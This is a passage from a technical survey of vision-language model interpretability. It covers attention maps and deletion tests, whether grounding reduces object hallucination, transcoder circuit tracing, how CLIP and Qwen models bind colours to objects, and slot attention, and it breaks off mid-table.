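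No region shows "left", but taking the maximum always links the word to some region, here the sphere. Only the highest entry in each row counts towards the first score, so training on this pair strengthens the meaningless link between "left" and the sphere. Yao and colleagues had a similar problem with padding, the empty tokens that bring short captions up to a standard length. Including padding made the model worse, probably because patches were matching it instead of real words, so Yao and colleagues left it out.

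Newer models still use both approaches. *FG-CLIP 2* (2025) starts from SigLIP 2 and adds captions for individual regions in its second training stage. *PowerCLIP* (Kawamura, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) matches phrases with sets of regions, since the meaning of a phrase may depend on several regions. *NeoMME* (2026), an encoder for searching documents, averages the best match for each word of a query, as in the table. In one example, the word "hour" in a question about electricity generation matched a chart's title, its axis label and the hour numbers.

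In these matching models, the link between a word and a region is part of the score calculation, so the cube region contributes 0.8/3 to the first score through the word "cube". But the score uses the region's vector, which by the last layer also contains information from the rest of the image, so the link doesn't show which pixels mattered. *NeoMME* warns that matches on background patches may have little to do with what is visible there, and treats its maps as a qualitative diagnostic.

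### A box, an attention map and a cause

Suppose we ask a model for a cube's colour, and it answers "red" and draws a box around the cube. The box is a second output that the model has learned to produce, and the model may have based it on different information from the answer.

An attention map shows how much weight the model gave each image patch while producing the word "red". Agarwal (2025) argues in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* that these weights show where information goes, but not whether it decides the answer. A patch may get a high weight even though hiding it would leave the answer the same. *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) uses heatmaps from an explanation method to create its region-phrase training pairs, so errors in the heatmaps can train the model to link phrases to the wrong regions.

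A deletion test can provide evidence that the cube region caused the answer by hiding the cube and checking whether the answer changes. Any black rectangle may disturb the model, so a good test also hides an equally large area elsewhere for comparison. Agarwal also proposes the reverse test, which keeps only the highlighted region and checks whether the model still gives the same answer.

Patching changes the model's internal activity instead of the picture. A researcher runs the model on pictures of a red cube and a blue cube, then copies the activity at one layer and position from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", the copied activity carried information about the colour. Patching can therefore locate information inside the network, which deletion can't do.

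### What deletion tests found

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested attention maps for chest X-rays. They divided each image into a grid, usually of 256 squares, covered one square at a time with grey, and measured how much the model's preference for its original answer fell. If attention showed what the model relied on, covering the squares that received the most attention would reduce that preference the most.

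For three versions of MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, the rank correlation between attention and these falls ranged from −0.05 to −0.17. For Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, it was −0.12. On a second dataset, MedGemma's correlations were about 0.06. Attention therefore gave almost no indication of which squares mattered. LLaVA-RAD had a higher correlation, 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the images 99.1% of the time, so it hardly used them.

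Covering one square at a time is a crude test, since signs of disease may spread over several squares and remain visible when one is hidden. The study also includes two X-ray classifiers whose heatmaps matched radiologists' outlines better than shuffled heatmaps did, which shows that the comparison with the outlines can detect a good heatmap. But Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report the square-by-square correlation for these classifiers, so we don't know how high a good heatmap would score on it.

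Attention can also pass a deletion test. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), hiding the regions with the most attention cut accuracy on V\* Bench from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. That attention came from a component built to find relevant regions, and V\* Bench asks about small details in large photographs, where hiding the relevant detail can remove the only evidence. Whether attention shows what a model relied on seems to depend on the model and the task.

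In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) tested boxes that models draw themselves. They trained small video models to answer questions in steps, with each step citing some frames and a box. They then blacked out either the cited boxes or random boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames. In CLEVRER, a set of artificial videos of colliding objects, hiding the cited boxes made 9.7% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 4.5% for random boxes. In NExT-QA, which uses real videos, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%.

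The cited boxes passed a check for whether they contained the named objects on both datasets, so this check can't show which citations matter. In NExT-QA, the named object was typically visible in 14 of the 16 frames, but a citation covered only two. Hiding the object in every frame made 10.2% of correct answers wrong, compared with 5.5% for hiding random areas. Many answers therefore depended somewhat on the object but hardly at all on the cited frames.

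The training data partly explains this. For NExT-QA, a larger model that had been given the right answer wrote the steps, and the same steps accompanied both a right and a wrong option. Training on them would therefore have done little to teach the small models to base their answers on the citations.

Covering parts of a picture with black boxes also makes it look unnatural. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, instead use an image-editing model to change the things that a vision-language model mentions in its written explanation. They tested several models on 120 examples and found many cases where the answer did not depend on those things as it should.

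Deletion can also miss evidence. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) searches for regions that change a model's answer when altered and uses them as training labels. With two models as judges, it found such regions for only about 40% of images. One reason is that altering a single region may not change the answer. For a question about whether an object casts a shadow, the method may pick out the object but miss the shadow.

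### Does grounding stop models from inventing objects?

Learning to connect words with image regions might lead a model to mention fewer objects that aren't in the picture, an error called object hallucination. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) tested this in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* with three language models, each connected to CLIP's image encoder. They trained versions with and without two grounding tasks. In one task, the model gave the box for a described object or described the contents of a box. In the other, it wrote captions that included a box for each object it mentioned.

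The researchers measured hallucination with CHAIR, the share of objects mentioned in a caption that aren't in the image, and FaithScore, the share of a caption's statements that another model judges to be true. They tested on COCO, which had supplied some of the training data, and on Objects365, which had not. In each cell, the first number is for training without grounding tasks and the second for training with both.

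| Language model | Invented objects, COCO | Invented objects, Objects365 | FaithScore, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 3.8% → 3.6% | 14.5% → 12.5% | 88.7 → 88.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.3% → 3.7% | 13.0% → 12.3% | 88.3 → 88.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% → 3.6% | 12.4% → 12.6% | 88.8 → 90.2 |

Llama-3's captions mentioned noticeably fewer nonexistent objects on Objects365, but their FaithScore fell slightly. The other changes were small and mixed. Models trained on both tasks gave the right box for 72–74% of descriptions in RefCOCO, so they had learned to locate objects, but this did not reliably make their captions more accurate.

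Yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present gave mixed results too. On one set of questions about Objects365 images, grounding raised Llama-3's accuracy from 65.6% to 69.7% when the absent objects were ones that often appear alongside those in the picture, but lowered it from 83.1% to 75.5% when the absent objects were random. A model that had only become more inclined to answer "no" would show the same pattern. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing both questions and captions because they reveal different errors.

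Geigle and colleagues also asked the grounded models to include boxes in their captions during the test. This reduced invented objects on Objects365 by up to 1.9 percentage points for the three models in the table, but the captions also mentioned fewer objects. In one case, a model described and drew a box for a woman who wasn't in the picture. In another, a model drew a box around a rhino and called it an elephant.

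Geigle and colleagues trained on less data than many other projects and couldn't rule out a benefit at larger scale. More recent studies have found other ways to reduce hallucination, but they don't repeat their comparison.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It traces one source of hallucination mainly to the model's output layer, which fails to turn accurate visual representations into the right words. If the representations are already accurate, more training in locating objects may not help much.

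Checking for visual evidence while the model writes seems more promising. The method in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) checks each object just before the model mentions it, and intervenes only if the evidence looks weak. It reduced CHAIR by 43.6% on one benchmark while keeping 99.6% of the correctly mentioned objects. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) instead focuses training on the words that depend most on the image, and gives examples in which this removes invented objects. Both methods address whether the words depend on the picture, which learning to draw boxes doesn't guarantee.

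### Tracing a path from image to word

Deletion tests treat the model as a closed box. Circuit tracing tries to follow information through it, using transcoders. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its input, it imitates one of the model's MLP blocks, taking the block's input and predicting its output. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained one for each MLP block in the language model, with 48 features active at a time. With a transcoder in place of every MLP block, a researcher can calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones:

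$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The earlier feature has activation $a_s$, and its connection to the later feature $t$ has strength $w_{s\to t}$. The total input to $t$ is $h_t$. The sum is exact only because the method fixes the attention weights and other nonlinear steps at their values for the current input.

Suppose a feature for planets has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.4 to a feature for Mars, while a feature for reddish surfaces has an activation of 1 and a connection of 0.3. They contribute 0.8 and 0.3 to the Mars feature's input, so about 73% of it comes from the planet feature. An attribution graph shows all such contributions, from the image and text tokens to the predicted word. It also includes the transcoders' errors, because transcoders only approximate the MLP blocks.

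Yang and colleagues applied this to Gemma 3 4B. They gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". In the graph, general visual features for planets led to more specific ones, and then to a feature that responded to both the appearance and the name of Mars. Some planet features also activated features for space shuttles, though the picture contained none.

They checked the Mars circuit by patching. When they suppressed its visual Mars features and activated Earth features found using a picture of Earth, later features and the final answer changed to Earth. This is good evidence that the features can control the answer, but they ran the experiment on the version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks. The original model may depend partly on information that the transcoders miss.

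Another graph covered a six-fingered hand that the model said had five fingers. Yang and colleagues traced a path from the image through a visual feature that combined hands with the number five. They found no feature for six in the graph and suggest that the model associates hands with five instead of counting. That is plausible, but a feature missing from the graph may still exist in the model. Suppressing the hand feature and checking whether the answer changes would test the explanation directly.

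These circuits depend on many human judgments. The researchers looked at the images and texts that most activated each feature, decided what it meant, and grouped similar features by hand. A graph could contain over a thousand features, and for each subject they also collected 20 to 100 related pictures to help interpret the features. For features active on image tokens, they relied partly on attention maps, which they admit were sometimes hard to read. They inspected the effects of interventions by eye and did not measure how often the method succeeds.

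The choice of labels may also explain a disagreement with earlier work. Yang and colleagues report that features combining visual and verbal meaning appear only from around layer 20, with possible exceptions for numbers. Wybitul and colleagues, who generated images to match words, found matches in the same model from layer one. The model's representations of a word and an image can point in a similar direction overall even if no single transcoder feature has a clear label for both.

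Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, also studied Gemma 3 4B, but checked their results by removing image patches. For a chosen word in a caption, they summed the feature contributions linked to each patch, then removed the ten patches with the highest totals. In their examples, removing the patches chosen with transcoders lowered the word's probability more than removing those chosen with sparse autoencoders. They show selected images rather than an average over many captions, and they don't compare with removing random patches.

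They also paired pictures with questions that can be answered without one, such as the sum of 20 and 30. Removing the highest-scoring patches then had almost no effect on the answer. This confirms that the model didn't need the image for these questions, but we learn little about transcoders from it, since removing any other patches would probably have had no effect either.

Damianos and colleagues then tested whether the shape of a graph could reveal a hallucination. They trained a simple classifier on five measurements, such as how many layers the paths crossed, using 150 answers, 100 of which GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated. Its AUC was 0.68, so it ranked a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The graphs contain some information about errors, but too little to identify them reliably.

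The features were rarely specific to one word. Of 40,960 features, only four were active for just one token, and about half were active for between 21 and 100 tokens. Requiring a feature to respond to only one token is strict, because a feature for dogs should respond to "dog", "puppy" and "terrier". But 45 features responded to every token tested, so their presence in a graph explains very little.

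### When the answer depends on both image and text

Agarwal argues that explaining the image and the text separately can hide how a model combines them. In his example, a model reads a chest X-ray and a doctor's note and diagnoses pneumonia. One explanation highlights cloudy areas in the lungs, and another highlights the word "cough". Both look reasonable, but the model may have relied on the note alone. LLaVA-RAD's answers hardly changed without the images, which shows that this can happen.

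Agarwal proposes replacing one input with a neutral one, such as a blank image, and measuring how much the output changes:

$$\Delta f_m=|f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}_{-m})|$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the full input, and $\mathbf{x}_{-m}$ is the same input with the image or the text replaced. Replacing both as well lets us measure their interaction, which is the result with both inputs, minus the results with each input alone, plus the result with neither. The table gives invented probabilities of a pneumonia diagnosis for two models.

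| | Both | Note only | X-ray only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the note | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Model that needs both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

For the second model, removing either input lowers the probability by 0.8. If we treated these drops as separate contributions, they would add up to 1.6, but a probability can't exceed 1. The diagnosis depends on the X-ray and the note together, so it makes no sense to divide the credit between them.

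When Agarwal made this argument in June 2025, he thought circuit tracing was largely limited to models that handle one kind of input. The two studies of Gemma have since put image and text tokens into the same graph, which answers part of his objection. But their graphs hold the attention weights fixed, and a question often determines which parts of the image the model uses through attention. If we ask about the sphere's colour instead of the cube's, the weights may change, and the graph for the first question can't show why.

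## Does alignment keep track of attributes and relations between objects?

To say what colour the sphere is, a model has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

Adding up word vectors shows why it is difficult to keep track of which attribute belongs to which object. Suppose "red" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "blue" is (0, 1, 0, 0), "cube" is (0, 0, 1, 0) and "sphere" is (0, 0, 0, 1). The words of "red cube and blue sphere" add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the words of "blue cube and red sphere". Other numbers or longer vectors wouldn't help, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. For the same reason, "cube to the left of sphere" and "sphere to the left of cube" have the same sum.

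A separate coordinate for each combination of colour and shape would distinguish the two scenes. With coordinates for red cubes, red spheres, blue cubes and blue spheres, the scenes become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). But eight colours and eight shapes would then need 64 coordinates instead of 16, and nothing the model learned about red cubes would carry over to red spheres.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how much a representation $Z$ reveals about binding. They describe a scene by a list $F$ of the features present and a list $O$ of the objects present. The binding information beyond the features is

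$$I(O;Z\mid F)=H(O\mid F)-H(O\mid Z,F)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, for someone who knows only the features. The second is the uncertainty that remains once they also know $Z$. If a scene has two objects and we know that red, blue, cube and sphere are all present, only two scenes are possible. If both are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. The word sum leaves it at one bit, while a representation that records the binding reduces it to zero.

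### Tests with swapped captions

Winoground (Thrush et al., 2022) was an early test of whether models use more than the individual words in a caption to match it with an image. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "people fall on the leaves" and "the leaves fall on people". A model passes the text test if it picks the right caption for each image, and the image test if it picks the right image for each caption. The group score counts the items on which the model passes both tests.

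A model that assigned similarities at random would get a group score of 16.7%. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports scores of 10.25% for a SigLIP model, 69.75% for GPT-4.1 and 85.5% for people. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may well do better.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score understates what models can do, because it requires all four comparisons to be correct. They instead count an item as correct if the two true pairs have a higher total similarity than the two false ones. By this measure GPT-4.1 scores 91.38% and SigLIP 67%. But guessing now scores 50%, so SigLIP is only 17 points above chance. It also isn't fair to compare GPT-4.1's score with the lower human score, which comes from the stricter measure.

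Smaller open models still have trouble with spatial relations. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, asked six of them three-choice questions, such as where a person is relative to a car. They answered 28–51% correctly, where guessing would get 33%. Three of the six scored 56–83% on questions about an object's colour. Chodavarapu generated the questions automatically and nobody checked them, so ambiguous questions may explain some of the errors.

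The same study shows how such tests can mislead. On 500 questions about parts and roles, the models were right 66–95% of the time when given only a grey image. One wrong option describes a pair of pants wearing a man, which a language model can reject without the image. A high score on swapped captions is evidence of binding only if the captions are equally plausible without the image.

### Where CLIP loses the pairing

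CLIP might fail such tests because its vectors don't record the pairing, or because its comparison of image and text vectors doesn't use it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh distinguished between these explanations in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They first tested whether CLIP could choose the right caption over a swapped one for artificial scenes with two objects. Its accuracy on three datasets was 0.56, 0.51 and 0.50, where guessing gives 0.50.

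Then they trained separate linear probes on the image vectors and the caption vectors. One probe, for example, predicted the cube's colour from the image vector. The training and test scenes contained different pairings of colour and object, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising the pairings. Accuracy was 0.95–0.99 for images and 0.99–1.00 for captions.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare these figures with guessing among all the possible attributes, which gives 0.12 or 0.25. That baseline is too low, because knowing which two colours are present, but not which object has which colour, is enough to be right half the time. Encoders that they trained only to register which attributes are present provide a better baseline. Probes on these encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for captions. CLIP's image vectors therefore clearly contain more than a list of attributes, while the margin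 for captions is smaller.

A search task gave similar evidence. A linear classifier had to tell from CLIP's image vector whether an image of many green spheres and red cubes also contained one red sphere. Adding the red sphere would hardly change a list of the image's features, because red things and spheres were already present. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, but CLIP's own comparison of images with captions stayed at chance.

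So the pairing seems to be present on both sides and to drop out when CLIP compares them. This can happen if the two encoders record it in different directions, as in these invented vectors:

| | What is present | Pairing, as images record it | Pairing, as captions record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a red cube and a blue sphere | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "red cube and blue sphere" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "blue cube and red sphere" | 1 | 0 | −1 |

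A probe on the captions can read the pairing from the last column. But the inner product of the picture with either caption is 1, so CLIP can't rank one above the other. If we move the last number of each caption into the middle column, the correct caption scores 2 and the swapped one scores 0.

Koishigarina and colleagues' remedy, LABCLIP, learns a matrix $A$ that does this kind of rearranging. It replaces CLIP's similarity $x\cdot y$ with $x\cdot Ay$, where $x$ is the image vector and $y$ the caption vector. Training uses swapped captions as wrong answers and changes only $A$. Accuracy on new scenes rose to 0.94–0.97, and the similarity between the weights of the image and caption probes rose from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78. A matrix can only rearrange what a vector contains, so this is strong evidence that the caption vectors already held the pairing.

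The gains are smaller on ordinary photographs. LABCLIP raised accuracy on the swapped captions of SugarCrepe, another benchmark, from 0.62 to 0.74 when trained on COCO captions, and to 0.68 when trained on web captions. LABCLIP is slightly worse than CLIP at classifying single objects.

### More objects, and more than one vector

Two objects are the easiest case. As Koishigarina and colleagues added objects to the scene, their image probes' scores fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6, while the caption probes' scores stayed above 0.8. Huang and colleagues put 18 coloured shapes in each image and studied DINOv2, the encoder trained only on images. The table gives the share of the binding information, beyond the features themselves, that each probe recovered.

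| What the probe reads | Type of probe | Binding information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 0.8% |
| Summary vector | Quadratic | 37.9% |
| Summary vector | Deep network | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors | Attention, then quadratic | 94.1% |

A linear probe adds up separate pieces of evidence, while a quadratic probe can multiply a reading of the colour by a reading of the shape. The deep network did only slightly better than the quadratic probe, so most of the binding information in the summary vector seems to take the form of such products. In a similar test on CLIP with up to seven colours and seven shapes, the share fell as the number of combinations grew. This may be why Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP fails at binding, even though linear probes work well for two objects.

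The patch vectors keep nearly everything, probably because a patch showing part of the cube can record the cube's colour and shape together. When a probe's target object was present, the probe's highest attention weight almost always fell on one of that object's patches. LLaVA-type models receive the patch vectors and not just a summary, so they start with much better information, though they may not use all of it.

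In ordinary search, CLIP also appears to depend more on the words in a query than on their order. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran 190 queries on about a million video frames. Cutting a query down to its nouns or keywords changed the ranking considerably, while reordering the words changed it less.

### How much does a better comparison recover?

If CLIP's vectors contain the pairing, a better way of comparing them might be enough to pass Winoground. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, tested one kind of correction in a study of what they call shared-content interference. Suppose an item has these invented similarities:

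| | First caption | Second caption |
|---|---|---|
| First picture (matches the first caption) | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Second picture (matches the second caption) | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other, so CLIP passes the text test. But the first caption scores higher with the second picture (0.36) than with its own (0.30), because the second picture lies closer to the content that both captions share. CLIP therefore fails the image test, and the item doesn't count towards the group score.

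Anudeep and Poddar remove this advantage with a step they call mean-erasure:

$$x'=x-(x\cdot\hat c)\,\hat c$$

Here $\hat c$ is the average of the two caption vectors, scaled to length one, and $x'$ is the image vector minus its component along $\hat c$. This is close to subtracting each picture's average score, which leaves 0.01 and −0.01 for the first picture and −0.005 and 0.005 for the second. All four comparisons are now correct.

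Mean-erasure raised the group score of one version of CLIP from 9% to 31%, and five CLIP and SigLIP models gained between 21 and 27 points. Anudeep and Poddar prove that mean-erasure never changes which caption the model scores highest for a picture, and that the group score after mean-erasure equals the text score before it. So on the remaining 69% of items, this version of CLIP picks the wrong caption for at least one picture.

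The 31% is only six points above chance. Random similarities pass the text test 25% of the time, so they would also reach a group score of 25% after mean-erasure. CLIP scored 22.7% on the 233 items that swap a relation, no better than chance, and 35.5% on items that swap objects. On ColorSwap, a test with swapped colours, the five models scored between 32.7% and 67.3%, so the newer encoders often choose the right colours.

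The study only partly supports Koishigarina and colleagues' diagnosis. Both find that CLIP's vectors contain information that its similarity scores don't reflect, but they correct different errors. Koishigarina and colleagues test which of two captions CLIP chooses for a single picture, and mean-erasure can't change these choices.

Another of Anudeep and Poddar's results, however, suggests that CLIP's vectors lack information about attributes and relations. They trained a small network to judge from CLIP's image and caption vectors whether the two match. It scored 50.0–51.5% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, which is chance, and they conclude that a better readout needs more than these vectors. But the swap categories contain only 245 and 666 examples, very few for learning to compare two long vectors. LABCLIP trained on far more captions and reached 0.74 on the same kind of test, so the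 vectors must contain some of the information. For pairs of coloured shapes, there is strong evidence that CLIP loses track of which colour belongs to which shape when it compares the vectors, but the encoders themselves may fail to record relations in photographs.

Anudeep and Poddar also tested LLaVA-1.5, which passes CLIP's patch vectors to a language model. Its text score was 46.75%, compared with 28.25% for the CLIP encoder it is built on. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the patches hold more binding information than the summary, but LLaVA-1.5 may also have scored higher because its language model understands the captions better.

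### How a language model links a colour to an object

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B finds the right patches in pictures of coloured shapes. They gave the model a picture of six objects and a caption that described five of them, so that the model's next words should describe the sixth. At the caption's last word, activity in the middle layers, around 19 and 20, varied mainly with the sixth object's position. In layers 23 to 27, it varied with the object's colour and shape.

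This suggests that the model first works out a location and then looks up what is there. Assouel and colleagues tested this idea by patching. In the cube scene, for example, the picture shows a red cube on the left and a blue sphere on the right, and the text reads "This is an image with a red cube and a", so the model should continue with "blue".

The researchers ran the same text with a second picture in which the objects had changed places, and copied the output of individual attention heads at the last word into the first run. The missing object is the blue sphere in both pictures, but it is on the left in the second. If a head carries the description "blue sphere", copying its output will not change the answer. If it carries the location "left", the model will use the object on the left of the first picture and answer "red". Copying the output of heads in layers 18 to 21 shifted the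 answer towards "red".

In a second test, they kept the locations the same and replaced the sphere with a different object, such as a green cone. Copying a location should then have no effect, while copying a description should change the answer to "green". Heads in layers 21 to 27 had this effect. So one group of heads passes on where the object is, and a slightly later group passes on what it looks like.

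Assouel and colleagues call the location signals position IDs. To change them directly, they used pictures with four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one shape. The model computes a vector called a key for each patch, and attention heads use the keys to decide which patches to read. The researchers averaged the difference between the keys at places $A$ and $B$ over many pictures, then used it to exchange the two places:

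$$D=\mathbb{E}[k_B-k_A],\qquad k_A'=k_A+D,\qquad k_B'=k_B-D$$

If the model finds the object by a position ID, it should now answer a question about the object at $A$ with the colour of the object at $B$. Changing layers 21 to 28 produced this result in 93–99% of cases, and changing only the earlier layers produced it far less often. Because $D$ is an average over pictures with different objects in each place, it can't stand for a particular colour or shape. It works more like a position label, which stays the same whichever object is there.

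Assouel and colleagues then asked whether weak position IDs cause binding errors. Models make more of these errors when objects share colours and shapes, and in such pictures the activity at the last word reflected the object's location less clearly. To test this, they replaced the activity at that word in layer 18 with the average from pictures where few objects share features and the missing object is in the same place. The table shows how often the model described the missing object correctly.

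| Grid | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, activity replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that weak position IDs cause some of the errors. But the replacement also gives the model the correct location, so some improvement is unsurprising if later layers use that location at all. The other half of the loss must have another cause, such as the step that reads the colour. All these experiments used one model and simple shapes on a grid. Assouel and colleagues don't know why shared features weaken the position IDs.

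### Looking at one object at a time

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) offer part of an explanation in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. They found that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vectors for a red T and a red L are more alike than those for a red T and a green L, which share neither colour nor shape. This is what we would expect if the model represents objects by combining reusable codes for colour and shape, instead of giving each combination its own code. Reusable codes let the model apply what it has learned about red to different objects, but they also make red objects easier to confuse. When the model searched for a green T, its attention went mostly to objects that shared the colour or the shape.

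People reduce this confusion by attending to one object at a time. Molmo-7B, an open vision-language model, does something similar in writing. Its developers trained it to give each object's coordinates before stating a count. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that as Molmo wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on one object, and that attention matched the coordinates most closely in layer 19. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with that for another, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates. If the second object came later in the model's usual order, Molmo continued from there and skipped the objects in between.

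The boxes in the previous section often had little to do with how the model reached its answer. Molmo's coordinates are better evidence, because changing where the model attends changes what it writes. The attention swap doesn't show that the final count depends on the coordinates, but in Qwen2.5-VL, switching off similar attention heads made the model much worse at its task.

Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to search and count. One gave the answer directly, and the other first listed each object's coordinates, colour and shape. Both learned to find a single target among 50 objects almost perfectly, but only the version that listed the objects could still do so when there were several targets, even though extra targets should make the task easier. When the two versions were trained to count up to 10 objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% for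 larger numbers, while the listing version continued to do well.

They conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but this holds at most for these artificial scenes. On real photographs, both versions did poorly even with numbers they had trained on. The pointing examples also gave the colour and shape of every object, so they contained much more information than a bare answer.

### What a list of concepts leaves out

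SpLiCE or a sparse autoencoder might describe both the cube scene and its colour-swapped version as "red, blue, cube, sphere". Even if people understand this list and removing "red" has the expected effect, the list can't explain why the model labels the cube red in one picture and blue in the other. In Qwen2-VL, that difference depends on position IDs, which are not concepts like those in the list. The images that most activate a position ID might have nothing in common except that something is in the top left corner.

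Listing the active features for each patch keeps more of the structure, because a reader can see "red" and "cube" in the same place. But the list doesn't show which patch the model will use for its answer. In Assouel and colleagues' key-swapping experiment, the model gave the wrong object's colour even though the picture hadn't changed and the patches still carried the right colours. A reader with an accurate map of the concepts in every patch could therefore still have mispredicted the model's answer.

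Slots, which give each object its own vector, and scene graphs, which list objects and their relations, are two proposals for making the pairings explicit. Swapped pictures are an easy way to test any method, because its descriptions of the two pictures should differ whenever the model's answers do.

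## Do representations split into objects work better than undivided ones?

If the cube and the sphere each have their own slot, the colour in the cube's slot can only be the cube's, which would solve the binding problem by design. Researchers call this approach object-centric learning and usually train the networks without labels. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method that most current work builds on.

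### How slots compete for patches

Slot attention turns many patch vectors into a few slots. The slots start out as random vectors. In each round, the network scores how well every patch fits every slot, then converts the scores into shares:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{M_{il}}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of patch $i$, $s_j$ is slot $j$, and $K$ is the number of slots. The learned maps $k$ and $q$ turn patches and slots into vectors of the same length, $D$. The sum runs over slots, so the shares of each patch add up to 1, and one slot's share can grow only if other slots' shares shrink. In ordinary attention, each slot's shares add up to 1 over the patches, so every slot could concentrate on the cube.

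Each slot then receives the weighted average of the patches it has won:

$$u_j=\frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\,v(x_i)}{\sum_i a_{ij}}$$

where $v$ is another learned map. Here is an invented example with three patches and two slots.

| | Score, slot A | Score, slot B | Share, slot A | Share, slot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube patch | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Sphere patch | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Floor patch | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

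Slot A's shares add up to 1.65, so the cube patch makes up 0.88/1.65, or 53%, of its update. The sphere patch makes up 54% of slot B's. A small recurrent network then combines each update with the slot's previous value. Slot A now resembles the cube more than before, so it will probably get a larger share of the cube in the next round. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds.

The training signal comes from reconstruction. In the original version, a decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask showing where the slot applies, and the combined pictures have to match the input. This worked very well for simple coloured shapes but not for realistic scenes. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) found that on rendered scenes with detailed objects, slot attention did about as well as cutting the picture into regular blocks.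 They suspect that a network can reduce its pixel error quickly by getting the colours right, without finding any objects.

Their model, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the patch features of a frozen DINO encoder instead of pixels:

$$\hat h_i=\sum_j m_{ij}\,\hat h_{ij},\qquad L=\sum_i\|\hat h_i-h_i\|^2$$

The DINO feature of patch $i$ is $h_i$, slot $j$'s reconstruction of it is $\hat h_{ij}$, and the masks $m_{ij}$ sum to 1 over the slots. DINO features vary little within an object, so a slot can reconstruct a whole dog more easily than half a dog and half a sofa.

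Someone still has to choose the number of slots, usually seven for photographs. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) points out that the right division depends on the task, since a tree can be one object or a collection of branches and leaves.

### Unseen combinations in synthetic worlds

A common argument for slots is that they should help a model trained on red cubes and blue spheres cope with a blue cube. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) tests this in three synthetic worlds: textured shapes (CLEVRTex), vehicles (Super-CLEVR) and everyday objects (MOVi-C). In CLEVRTex, eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials make 192 possible combinations. The test pictures contain only objects from 20% of these combinations, none of which appear in training. The training pictures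 use 80% of the combinations in the easy version, 40% in the medium one and 20% in the hard one.

A small transformer, trained from scratch, answered questions about the pictures using either DINOv2's 256 patch vectors or seven slots from DINOSAURv2, a DINOSAUR model trained on DINOv2 features. Having fewer vectors might itself help, so Kapl and colleagues also used a learned attention layer to compress the patch vectors into seven. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the unseen CLEVRTex combinations.

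| Answering model | Image representation | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 256 patches | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
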